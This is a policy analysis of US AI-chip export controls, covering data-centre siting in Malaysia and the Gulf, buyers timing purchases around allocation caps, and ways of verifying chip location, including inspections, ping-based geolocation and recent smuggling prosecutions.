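Training runs can go almost anywhere with power, while services for local customers have more reason to stay nearby. A signal takes at least 150 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Virginia and back, a delay that a bank processing card payments would notice but a developer training a model for three months would not. Some laws also require data to stay in the country. India's central bank, for instance, has required payment companies to store their data in India since 2018.

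Finally, where data centres are built depends on financing. The Gulf states can fund huge projects with government money and wait years for a return, while most private developers have to satisfy lenders. CSIS counted nine Tier 1 partners with more than a gigawatt of planned AI data centre capacity, but only four Tier 2 countries. That gap reflected decisions companies had mostly made before BIS published its list.

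### Johor

CSIS projected that Malaysia's data centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, passing that of every country except the United States and China by 2026. Much of the construction has been in Johor, which is joined to Singapore by a causeway about a kilometre long. Johor could offer land and electricity when Singapore had nearly run out of both. Singapore's decision to stop approving data centres probably did more to start the boom than anything the US government did.

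American rules did add demand, though not in the way BIS wanted. After 2022, Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could still rent them abroad. Gibson Dunn says the controls led them to use foreign data centres more. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, or 18% of the country's projected capacity. Not all of that is due to the controls, because TikTok has many users in Southeast Asia and would have wanted servers near them anyway. Still, the clearest effect of American chip policy on data-centre construction in Malaysia was to increase it.

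The AI Diffusion Rule would have worked in the opposite direction. CSIS reports that nearly half of Malaysia's projected capacity was for advanced AI chips. If that meant 1.7 gigawatts of B200s, it would equal about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, almost 40 times the country allocation. American and other Tier 1 companies could have filled the data centres under their own limits, but because each could place only 7% of its chips in Malaysia, they would have needed almost 28 million H100-equivalents between them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 to China by the end of 2025. That was roughly a third of China's total, and China has about a tenth of the world's, which implies a world total of very roughly 20 million. The stock was growing fast enough to pass 28 million during 2026, but not every company would have wanted to put chips in Malaysia.

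CSIS therefore expected Malaysia to lose more than any other country, and Australia to gain much of the business. It's very hard to tell whether any of this happened in the four months before BIS abandoned the rule. If a company had moved a project from Johor to Sydney in March 2025, it might have been avoiding the 7% limit, or it might have preferred Australia's power supply and ready-made data halls. It would be easier to attribute the move to the rule if the company had given it as the reason, the decision had come after January, and similar projects in places without the limit had gone ahead unchanged.

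Oracle, for example, could have made room under the rule for its Malaysian plans by building more in the United States, and it soon began building a great deal there for OpenAI. But OpenAI announced Stargate, the programme behind much of that construction, eight days after BIS announced the rule. Demand from such a large customer explains Oracle's American data centres much better than the limit on its Malaysian ones does.

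American pressure changed how Malaysia handled chips. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked for help ensuring that servers reached the right data centres and did "not suddenly move to another ship", the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Lim (2025), in *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips*, also attributed the tighter monitoring to that pressure. In July, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country, according to an AFP report carried by Seed Daily. Because these measures affect chips leaving Malaysia, they give no one a reason to build data centres elsewhere, except those planning to smuggle chips.

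### The Gulf

The effect of American rules is easier to see in the Gulf, because buyers there already needed a licence for every advanced chip. A developer could construct a data centre without US approval but could not fill it with those chips, so US officials controlled when the chips arrived and who received them. People wanted to build there because of the region's gas, sunshine and sovereign wealth funds, which American rules did not create.

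CSIS found modest plans for the next few years and much larger plans after that. G42 and its data centre business Khazna had 406 megawatts planned across 13 sites, an average of 31 megawatts each, but were aiming for five gigawatts across the Middle East. Google was considering three gigawatts near an energy park in Saudi Arabia. Filled with B200s, that site would hold about 3.4 million H100-equivalents. To stay within the 7% limit, Google would have needed nearly 50 million in total. The limit would have been a real obstacle to a project of that size for several years, even for one of the world's largest owners of AI chips.

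The 2025 deals replaced that limit, so the volumes Washington approved now matter more than any percentage. When a finished hall stands empty until a licence arrives, US rules are plainly causing the delay. But other causes have since become harder to rule out. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. A project that ran late in 2026 may have been held up by licensing or by its backers' fear of missile attacks.

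### Same building, different owner

A data centre in Johor may have a Malaysian landlord, an American company that owns the chips and a Chinese customer that rents them, so its location doesn't settle which government has power over it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where companies have their headquarters with where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov add that neither a company's headquarters nor its activity in a country is enough to establish that the country's government has control.

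US rules have increasingly favoured American owners, most recently in the November 2026 exemption for data centres in Malaysia and four other countries. Suppose a Malaysian company has built a 40-megawatt hall and wants 20,000 B200s. It can apply for a licence and wait, lease the hall to an American cloud company that would buy the chips and install them there, or sell itself to an American parent. Neither the lease nor the sale would change the hall's location or power use.

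The change of owner still matters. The American company chooses the customers and earns the profit from renting out computing power, while the Malaysian company collects rent for the building. BIS can demand the American company's records and punish it at home if it breaks the rules, which should make diversion less likely. But Malaysia still controls the electricity, the permits and the police, so an ownership exemption does little to reduce the risk of a host government seizing the chips. Only a limit on location addresses that risk, which is a good reason not to treat the two measures as substitutes.

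The November 2026 exemption also makes the ownership statistics harder to interpret. The five largest owners increased their share from 63% to 71% before the exemption existed and while BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, so neither can explain much of the increase. From 2027, their share could rise because American companies are taking over halls that local firms would otherwise have filled. Comparing Johor with the Philippines, where buyers generally don't need a licence, would help test this. If construction in Johor keeps pace with construction in the Philippines while more of Johor's chips become American-owned, the exemption will have changed who owns the chips without changing where data centres are built.

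## How buyers time purchases around a limit

A company that can't move its data centre can still choose when to buy the chips for it. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a large shipment could reach Malaysia in April 2025 without a licence, but from mid-May the same shipment would have needed one and might have used part of the country's allocation.

### Buying before the deadline

BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025 and gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May, to comply. Goods already on their way to a buyer on that date could continue without a licence if they arrived by 16 June. A server flies from Taiwan to Malaysia in about five hours, so this allowance mainly saved carriers from turning goods back. A seller could have gained a few weeks by loading a slow ship on 14 May, but only for a customer who had placed an order.

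Suppose a Malaysian company planned to install 10,000 chips in August, at $40,000 each including equipment. If it takes delivery in May instead, it has to finance $400 million for three more months, which costs $8 million at 8% a year. If the equipment lasts five years, three idle months also waste a twentieth of its value, or $20 million. Buying early therefore costs $28 million. If the company expects an $80 million profit from the chips and would lose all of it without a licence, buying early makes sense when the company thinks the chance of being refused a licence is above 35%.

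A company that needed 1,500 chips had no such reason to hurry, because the small-order exception would cover it. A buyer in the UAE had no such reason either, because advanced chips already needed licences there. The incentive was strongest for large buyers in countries such as Malaysia, India and Poland, which had been able to import freely.

Even those buyers had few ways to get chips sooner within the 120 days, because Nvidia's newest chips had long waiting lists. Most companies could only bring forward orders they had already made or pay someone else for an earlier place in the queue. If Malaysian buyers rushed, other buyers probably got their chips later.

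### Whether early chips would have counted

BIS left it unclear whether these early purchases would have counted towards a country's allocation. AGORA's copy of the regulation counts chips "licensed" from 2025 onwards and excludes those exported before 2025. A chip that reached Poland without a licence in February 2025 fits neither description, so the text, read literally, would have left it out of the total.

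But BIS wrote in the rule's introduction that it would count exports from 13 January, while its public information page gave the date as 1 January. BIS would also have had trouble counting these exports. It planned to track allocations using the purchase orders that companies sent with their licence applications, and companies did not have to send purchase orders for unlicensed shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia.

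Doubt about whether imports would count toward the country's limit hardly mattered to an individual buyer, which was better off hurrying either way. Suppose a company imports 20,000 H100s in April. It has its chips whether or not they count. The country can still license another 50,000 if they don't, but everyone else has only 30,000 left to share if they do.

Governments had more reason to care which chips counted against a country's allocation. The UAE's imports already needed licences, so chips licensed that spring would have counted under any reading of the rule. Malaysia, whose imports did not yet need licences, could have imported the same number without using any of its allocation.

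### Five buyers and 50,000 chips

Once the rule applied, buyers would have had to worry about other buyers as well as the deadline, because BIS would have refused applications after a country used up its allocation.

Suppose five buyers in one country want 65,000 H100-equivalents between them, against an allocation of about 50,000. Here is what each would get under four ways of sharing it:

| Buyer | Wants | First come, first served | Same proportion for all | Reserved shares | Auction |
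|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 30,000 | 30,000 | 23,100 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Telecoms company | 15,000 | 15,000 | 11,500 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Bank | 10,000 | 5,000 | 7,700 | 0 | 10,000 |
| University group | 6,000 | 0 | 4,600 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Hospital group | 4,000 | 0 | 3,100 | 4,000 | 0 |

BIS chose first come, first served. The table assumes that the buyers apply in the order shown and that officials would license part of the bank's order. Each application needed a purchase order, but that order could be conditional on approval, so buyers risked little by applying. A bank that needed its chips in late 2026 would have had good reason to apply in May 2025. Its licence would normally have lasted only a year, so it would have had to take the chips early or ask for an extension. Buyers could have claimed three years' allocation within weeks, and the public dashboard would have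 shown them all how fast it was running out.

US customs officials handle a similar rush under some import quotas by treating all goods presented at the opening hour as having arrived together. If the goods exceed the quota, each importer can bring in the same proportion of what it presented. In the example, every buyer would receive 77% of its order. This removes the advantage of applying a minute earlier, but it rewards buyers for exaggerating their orders. If the cloud company asks for 60,000 chips, total requests rise to 95,000 and its share comes to 31,600, which is more than it wanted. A deposit that buyers lose if they don't take the chips would discourage this.

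Officials could reserve a share of the chips, such as 10,000 for universities and hospitals, and allocate the rest by queue. A university could then wait to buy until it had the money and a building. But officials would have to decide who qualified, and reserved chips that no university or hospital wanted would go unused unless the reservation expired.

Suppose that in the auction the bank would pay $6,000 for the right to buy one chip, the cloud company $5,000, the telecoms company $3,000, the hospitals $2,000 and the universities $1,000. At a price of $3,000, buyers take all 50,000 rights and the auction raises $150 million. Applying early brings no advantage, and officials learn how much the cap is costing buyers, but the universities and hospitals get nothing.

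BIS probably couldn't have run such an auction. US law forbids it from charging a fee to consider a licence application, and the constitutional ban on export taxes might also apply. The host government could have held the auction and kept the money, which might have made the cap easier to accept, but under the rule it had no say over who received licences. It would have been more practical to improve the queue by reserving some chips for public institutions, then requiring deposits from all other buyers and giving each the same proportion of what it requested.

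Small orders could also have relieved the shortage. The text apparently allowed a buyer to combine a licence with the yearly exception for about 1,700 chips. If all five buyers had used the exception in 2025 and again in January 2026, they would have received 17,000 chips that way and needed only 48,000 from the allocation. Each buyer could have filled its order by waiting a few months for its last 1,700 chips, but would have had to trust the others not to take more of the allocation first.

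### Reasons to wait

Each national validated end user had its own limit, so it did not compete with others for its allowance, but it had to time its purchases to when that limit rose. A company that held the maximum of 120,000 H100s in March 2026 could have added none that month, but its limit would have risen to 170,000 on 1 April. Ten such companies would each have wanted 50,000 more on the same day.

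Factories produce chips every week, so someone would have had to store them until the next quarter began. The exception for chip manufacturing also covered storage, and chips held under it didn't count towards the country allocation. BIS might well have treated company limits the same way. In that case, chips could have sat in a Johor warehouse throughout March and gone to a nearby data centre on 1 April. If BIS had raised the limit daily, by about 550 chips, instead of quarterly, companies would have had less reason to bunch their deliveries. The bunching would have been worse in 2027, because the limit rose in January and then stayed the same all year.

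A company could also wait for a chip with advantages that TPP doesn't measure, such as better memory or lower electricity use. Fifty thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts, while 22,000 B200s have about the same total TPP and draw 44. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, the B200s would save about $18 million a year. Any buyer might wait for a more efficient chip, but one with a fixed allowance has a stronger reason to, since each old chip it buys leaves less of the allowance for better ones.

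An older chip is sometimes the better use of an allowance measured in total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's GB300 has a very high TPP because of its 4-bit speed, but it reads memory no faster than a B200. A country's allocation would have covered about 13,000 GB300s or 50,000 H200s, and the H200s would have had more than twice the total memory bandwidth. A company that mainly ran chatbots, whose speed often depends on memory bandwidth, might have stocked up on H200s before Nvidia stopped making them.

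Waiting is much riskier when buyers share an allowance. If the bank in the earlier example waits for a better chip, the telecoms company may use the allowance first.

### What reached Malaysia in early 2025

Taiwan makes many of the servers that contain Nvidia's chips, so its export records give some idea of how buyers behaved before the deadline. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* cites those records and puts Malaysia's imports at $1.12 billion in January, $627 million in February, $1.96 billion in March and $2.74 billion in April. The four-month total was $6.45 billion, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025).

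The peak in April, the last full month before companies had to comply, looks like a rush to beat the deadline. In an April post about the March figures, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Heim wrote that such a rush might explain them, but that Malaysia might also be processing the chips before sending them elsewhere.

Imports were already growing very fast. Nenni, in *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record*, reposts an anonymous account's totals of $817 million for 2022 and $1.28 billion for 2023. If those are right, imports grew 3.8-fold in 2024, before BIS announced any cap. Had they kept growing steadily at that rate, imports in the first four months of 2025 would have totaled about $3.7 billion, nearly 60% of what arrived. That leaves $2.7 billion to explain. An estimate based on two annual totals is fragile, but it makes the surge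 look much less unusual.

Nvidia was also introducing its Blackwell generation of chips, which includes the B200. The company reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter that ended in January 2025. In the next quarter, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of its $34 billion revenue from data centre processors, or about $23 billion. Blackwell sales therefore roughly doubled in the same months that Malaysia's imports surged. Malaysia had so many data centres under construction that it would have received a good share of these chips even without a deadline.

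Nvidia's filings don't show how many chips went to Malaysia, because they break down revenue by where customers receive their bills. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue but less than 2% of its shipments.

The trade figures are also rough. The customs category for computers includes cheap laptops as well as AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware, and published totals for March alone range from $1.87 billion to $2.40 billion. Some of the servers may have left the country soon after arriving, since Malaysia is a major centre of AI server production, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains*. Others may have served Chinese customers who never took the chips out of Malaysia. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used to* (2025) describes a report that Chinese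 engineers flew to Malaysia in March with hard drives full of data for building AI models. Such customers would have wanted more computing power with or without a country cap.

Like Malaysia, Mexico was in Tier 2, and Taiwan's exports there tripled in April, the Taipei Times reported. But Mexico mostly assembles servers for the American market, and the rule exempted chips passing through factories, so the cap gave buyers there little reason to hurry. Strong demand for AI servers and fear of American tariffs better explain Mexico's increase. Tariffs explain less of Malaysia's increase, except for servers that went on to the United States.

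If the cap had caused most of the surge, shipments to Malaysia should have dropped after 13 May, when BIS said it would not enforce the rule. But Taiwan's total exports of information and communications technology rose from $18.8 billion in April to a record $19.9 billion in May, according to The Tribune's *Taiwan's exports surged to record high for 19th straight month in May*. Those exports went all over the world, so this is only a rough test. In June, the Taipei Times (2025) quoted a Taiwanese official who saw signs that some customers had bought early and who expected a weaker third quarter, but she was discussing exports in general.

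Some Malaysian buyers probably brought deliveries forward, as the sums involved gave them good reason to. But the evidence doesn't show that these early deliveries accounted for most of the increase.

### Chinese orders for the H20

Chinese buyers faced a different threat that spring. After BIS tightened its controls in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. Its TPP was about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which BIS's controls on less powerful chips would have covered it. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, but it reads memory faster than an H100, which makes it useful for running trained models.

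On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. It gave no notice period, but news reports since January had said that officials were considering this. A week earlier, The Information had reported that Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year.

Demand for the H20 would probably have jumped even if nobody had expected a new restriction, though fear of one may have led buyers to stockpile and made these orders larger. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model that anyone could download, and Chinese cloud companies hurried to offer it to their customers. They needed chips for running models, and the H20 was the best one Nvidia could sell them.

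Most of those orders were never delivered. Nvidia reported selling $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April, before the licence requirement stopped sales, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. Its total revenue from China was about $5.5 billion, almost the same as in the previous quarter.

If Nvidia had shipped the other $2.5 billion, its Chinese revenue would have risen by about 45%, to $8 billion. Even that would not have been unusual, because the revenue had grown by nearly 50% in each of two quarters during 2024. The $16 billion in orders shows that Chinese companies wanted many more chips, though it may overstate what they would have bought, since companies that expect a shortage often order more than they need. Nvidia's filings suggest that they had not built up a large extra stock before the restriction took effect.

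### How much notice to give

BIS explained the 120 days by citing US law, which calls for export rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely". Companies needed time to understand a complicated rule and comment on it. The delay was useful because exporters could have asked BIS, before anyone had to comply, to decide which early shipments would count.

The delay could also have let in more chips than the cap would have allowed. If Malaysia's $6.45 billion of imports over four months had all been AI servers, at $40,000 per chip, they would have contained about 160,000 chips. Even if only a third of that was AI servers that stayed in the country, Malaysia would have received more than 50,000 chips, roughly its whole three-year allocation.

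Restrictions that take effect immediately and without warning prevent buyers from stockpiling ahead of a limit, but they can be expensive for sellers. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the April quarter, mainly for H20 stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had already agreed to buy. Such restrictions also hurt customers that have built data halls for chips that no longer arrive.

BIS has tried shorter compliance periods. It gave exporters only 15 days to comply with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a companion rule on chip manufacturing that took effect on 16 January. In October 2023, it announced new controls on China with 30 days' notice, but within a week the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement for its main AI chips applied immediately, so Chinese buyers lost the weeks they had been counting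 on.

A cap could start counting chips on the day it is announced while giving companies longer to complete the paperwork. BIS seems to have had something like this in mind when it wrote that exports would count from 13 January. For this to work, BIS would have needed sellers to report unlicensed shipments made during the 120 days before companies had to comply. Early buyers would still have taken chips from other buyers' share, so BIS would also have had to reserve some of the allocation for those who couldn't buy early.

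Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply, so a company that spent $28 million to beat the deadline wasted its money. Buyers may be slower to act on the next deadline, which would reduce stockpiling but leave more of them unprepared if BIS enforces it.

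## Checking that chips stay where they were licensed

A company can buy its chips legally and fly them to Shenzhen a week later. BIS's tally of licences wouldn't change, because it records what officials approved, not where the chips are now. To enforce a cap, someone has to check, months or years after the sale, whether thousands of servers, each small enough to move by van, are still in the building they were licensed for.

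### Vetting buyers and comparing records

According to AGORA's copy of the text, the AI Diffusion Rule would have required companies seeking approval as validated end users to have no ties to Chinese military or intelligence bodies, including joint research. They would also have had to report nearly all Chinese ownership stakes and loans. Applicants for national approval would have had to list their current and potential customers as well.

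Small buyers only had to sign a statement that they hadn't used up their yearly allowance. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* asks how BIS would catch a false statement if the agency kept no record of its own. It also points out that a company with no allowance left could buy through another company that still had some, and that sellers generally can't see whether a customer passes its chips on.

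Vetting works best on buyers with a history, which a new front company lacks. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, found the same route, using shell companies and false paperwork, in four federal cases since 2025.

Officials can also compare records. Nvidia sells a chip to a server maker, which sells the server to a distributor or data centre, and customs officers log it on the way. If all these records listed serial numbers, officials could look for servers that entered Malaysia but never appeared in a Malaysian data centre's accounts. But customs statistics mostly give values and broad categories. They can reveal a large leak, as the gap between China's and Malaysia's records did, but investigators can't use them to locate particular servers.

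People can also falsify the records. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men associated with the American server maker Supermicro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the defendants had a Southeast Asian company order servers and helped it prepare documents naming it as the end user, and that a logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes that the company is not a defendant.

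Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At $40,000 per chip, including equipment, that is about 62,500 chips, more than BIS's allocation for a whole Tier 2 country. A cap might have helped, because a company buying that many chips would have needed national approval, which involves much closer vetting. To avoid that, the smugglers could have split the purchases across 37 small-order allowances, using a different shell company for each. This would have taken a lot of paperwork, but a group moving billions of dollars of servers could probably have managed it.

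### Twice-yearly inventories

Approved companies would have had to send BIS an inventory twice a year and keep their records for five years. The regulation was inconsistent about the deadlines, giving 15 January and 15 July in one passage and 1 February and 1 August in another. The second passage required a count of the chips installed at each facility but, read literally, excluded facilities outside Tier 1, where BIS most needed the information. BIS could have filled this gap using the first passage, which required approved companies to list all the chips they had received.

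An inventory can be months out of date. If a company ships chips to China on 1 July, its inventory won't show this until the following January, even if the company reports honestly. A dishonest company can leave the missing chips on the list or record them as broken. Suppose a company with 320,000 chips claims that 5% fail each year. It could sell 16,000 working chips, report them as scrap and buy replacements without exceeding its limit. BIS could make this much harder by requiring companies to return broken chips to the manufacturer or destroy them in front of a witness.

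Self-reporting is still useful with large companies, because lying to BIS is a crime and a cloud company that did it could lose its approval everywhere it operated. It is less useful with a shell company that has three employees and a rented warehouse, because such a company has much less to lose.

### Dummy servers

BIS could also have inspected approved companies' records and sites. The Supermicro case, if prosecutors are right, shows how a site visit can fail. The Justice Department alleges that the defendants set up thousands of nonworking replica servers where the Southeast Asian company was supposedly storing its purchases, used some of them for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025, and later prepared them for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas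 and their boxes.

An inspector who only counted boxes or read stickers might have passed that warehouse. It would be much better to choose servers at random, plug them in and test the chips. This doesn't take long. If 5% of a company's servers are dummies, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If they are all dummies, the inspector will find one on the first test.

Inspections also work better when owners can't predict them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, criticizes a bill in Congress for requiring only "periodic" audits, which would give owners time to move incriminating equipment. The criticism seems right, and random or short-notice visits would be better. However, American inspectors need the host government's cooperation to enter a building in Johor, and each official who hears about a visit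 beforehand might warn the owner.

### Measuring distance by delay

The AI Diffusion Rule asked applicants for national approval to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country, and gave "ping times to nearby secure servers" as an example. A ping is a short message that asks for a reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time the reply takes puts a limit on how far away the chip can be:

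maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the reply takes one millisecond to arrive, the chip is within about 100 kilometres. The table applies this to a server in Singapore, which is about 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province.

| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be | Johor | Kuala Lumpur | Jakarta | Hainan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | possible | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
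| 5 ms | 500 km | possible | possible | ruled out | ruled out |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | possible | possible | possible | ruled out |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | possible | possible | possible | possible |

Slow equipment and indirect cables can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but no signal from Hainan can travel faster than light. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious official would allow 150 kilometres for each millisecond of a round trip instead of 100. A chip that replied to Singapore within five milliseconds would then be at most 750 kilometres away, which would rule out China.

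The method can't distinguish Johor from Singapore. Crossing the causeway between them adds only a hundredth of a millisecond to a signal's round trip, and a busy router or a detour in the cable can easily add more. BIS could therefore be confident that a chip was near the causeway without knowing whether it belonged in Malaysia's allocation or Singapore's.

Land borders with China are more worrying. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the border and 330 from the Chinese city of Nanning. A chip that replied to a server in Hanoi in four milliseconds could be in Vietnam, or it could have been driven to Nanning. To rule out Nanning, officials would need faster replies, to servers closer to the licensed data centre.

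### What makes a ping trustworthy

A quick reply proves only that something nearby answered. Each chip also needs a secret key that nobody can copy, so that the server can confirm the right chip replied. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. Brass and Aarne (2024) proposed such a system in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

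Suppose a smuggler has moved a chip to Shenzhen and left a small computer in Johor to reply in its place. If the computer forwards each message to the real chip, the journey of about 2,600 kilometres each way adds at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, and the delay reveals the move. But if the smuggler has extracted the chip's key, the computer can sign the number itself and pass the check. The system's security therefore depends on how hard the key is to extract. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already contain keys that customers use to check that a chip is genuine, so designers have an existing feature to build on.

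The servers that send the pings must be secure as well. If a data centre's owner can tamper with a server's clock or secretly move the server, its measurements can't be trusted. Signing also takes time, and if officials don't allow for it, a signature that takes three milliseconds makes a chip seem up to 300 kilometres farther away.

The hardest problem is a chip that doesn't reply to a ping, because it may be broken, switched off, behind a firewall or in China. Pings are therefore most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. If a company has 20,000 chips and 19,600 reply from the right area, inspectors can ask to see the other 400.

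Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had used a simpler method, hiding tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought were likely to reach China. Trackers can help investigators follow a suspicious delivery, but smugglers who know about the practice can search for them, and trackers wouldn't be practical for routine checks on millions of chips.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

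Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location, partly from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and that customers could choose whether to install it. An optional tool would help an honest company prove where its chips are, but a smuggler wouldn't install it.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes inspections, company attestations and pings as alternatives. Commerce would choose among them, so it could comply without requiring pings.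 The bill also limits the duty to what is practicable and feasible, terms that industry lawyers could dispute.

The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Techkoll (2026), a Swedish technology site relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that the text includes the Act. As of 9 December, both chambers still had to hold their final votes.

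The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked about it. Still, Nvidia has built similar software, which fits Foster's account, so "infeasible" seems too strong. "Untested" is a better objection. An obvious test would be to put a few thousand chips in known places, let skilled attackers try to fake their locations, and publish how often they succeeded.

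Customers might also object to an American company knowing where their equipment is and when they switch it on. The system could reduce this concern by recording only the country or region a chip is in, and it would not need to read customers' data. These limits may not reassure a foreign government. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20 chip, citing American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and has argued that building in secret controls would give hackers a way to attack them.

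Hacking is a much more serious worry for a remote off switch than for a location ping, because a chip can report its location without giving anyone the power to disable it. But any compulsory software may contain mistakes, and a mistake in Nvidia's software could affect millions of chips at once. Keeping the location function small, separate and open to outside inspection would reduce this risk a good deal.

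The direct cost looks low. If a secure server costs $50,000 a year to run, 200 of them around the world would cost $10 million a year. Spread over a million chips exported each year, that is $10 per chip, and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. Engineering and replacing chips that couldn't support the system would add to this, but chip companies are probably more worried about losing customers who don't want tracking. Three location-technology companies told congressional leaders that reliable verification would increase sales by speeding up export approvals, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying NBC News. Those companies would profit from the requirement, so both sides have a financial stake in their forecasts.

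### How many chips reach China illegally

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies heavily on press reports of individual deals and sellers. Reporters find only some of the deals, and sellers have reasons to exaggerate how many chips they can get.

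Epoch AI's figure of about 660,000 H100-equivalents covers the years through 2025, so the two estimates are compatible. But they are not fully independent, because anyone studying the subject has to use many of the same news stories and court cases.

The court cases account for a small part of that total. If all $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case went to China, they would have contained between about 62,500 and 140,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of H100s and B200s. That would be 10% to 20% of Epoch AI's total. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That would be nearly 13,000 chips in about three weeks.

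Other cases are smaller. In October 2025, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling offences. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, which is about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips if each had eight.

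### Megaspeed

The most prominent investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. The following month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and local police checked a site in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

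On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment in the Supermicro case that added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used front companies to hide that server orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports that prosecutors also allege Liaw told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed.

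No court has ruled on these allegations. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives. Sun signed a plea agreement in September. Megaspeed is not a defendant. Tom's Hardware reports that it has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips. Given the dummy servers in the Supermicro case, an audit would be convincing only if outsiders chose which chips to test. House Democrats have asked whether officials halted or mishandled the Commerce investigation, but they have not shown that anyone did. Scribner (2026) reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Nvidia's chief executive broke the law.

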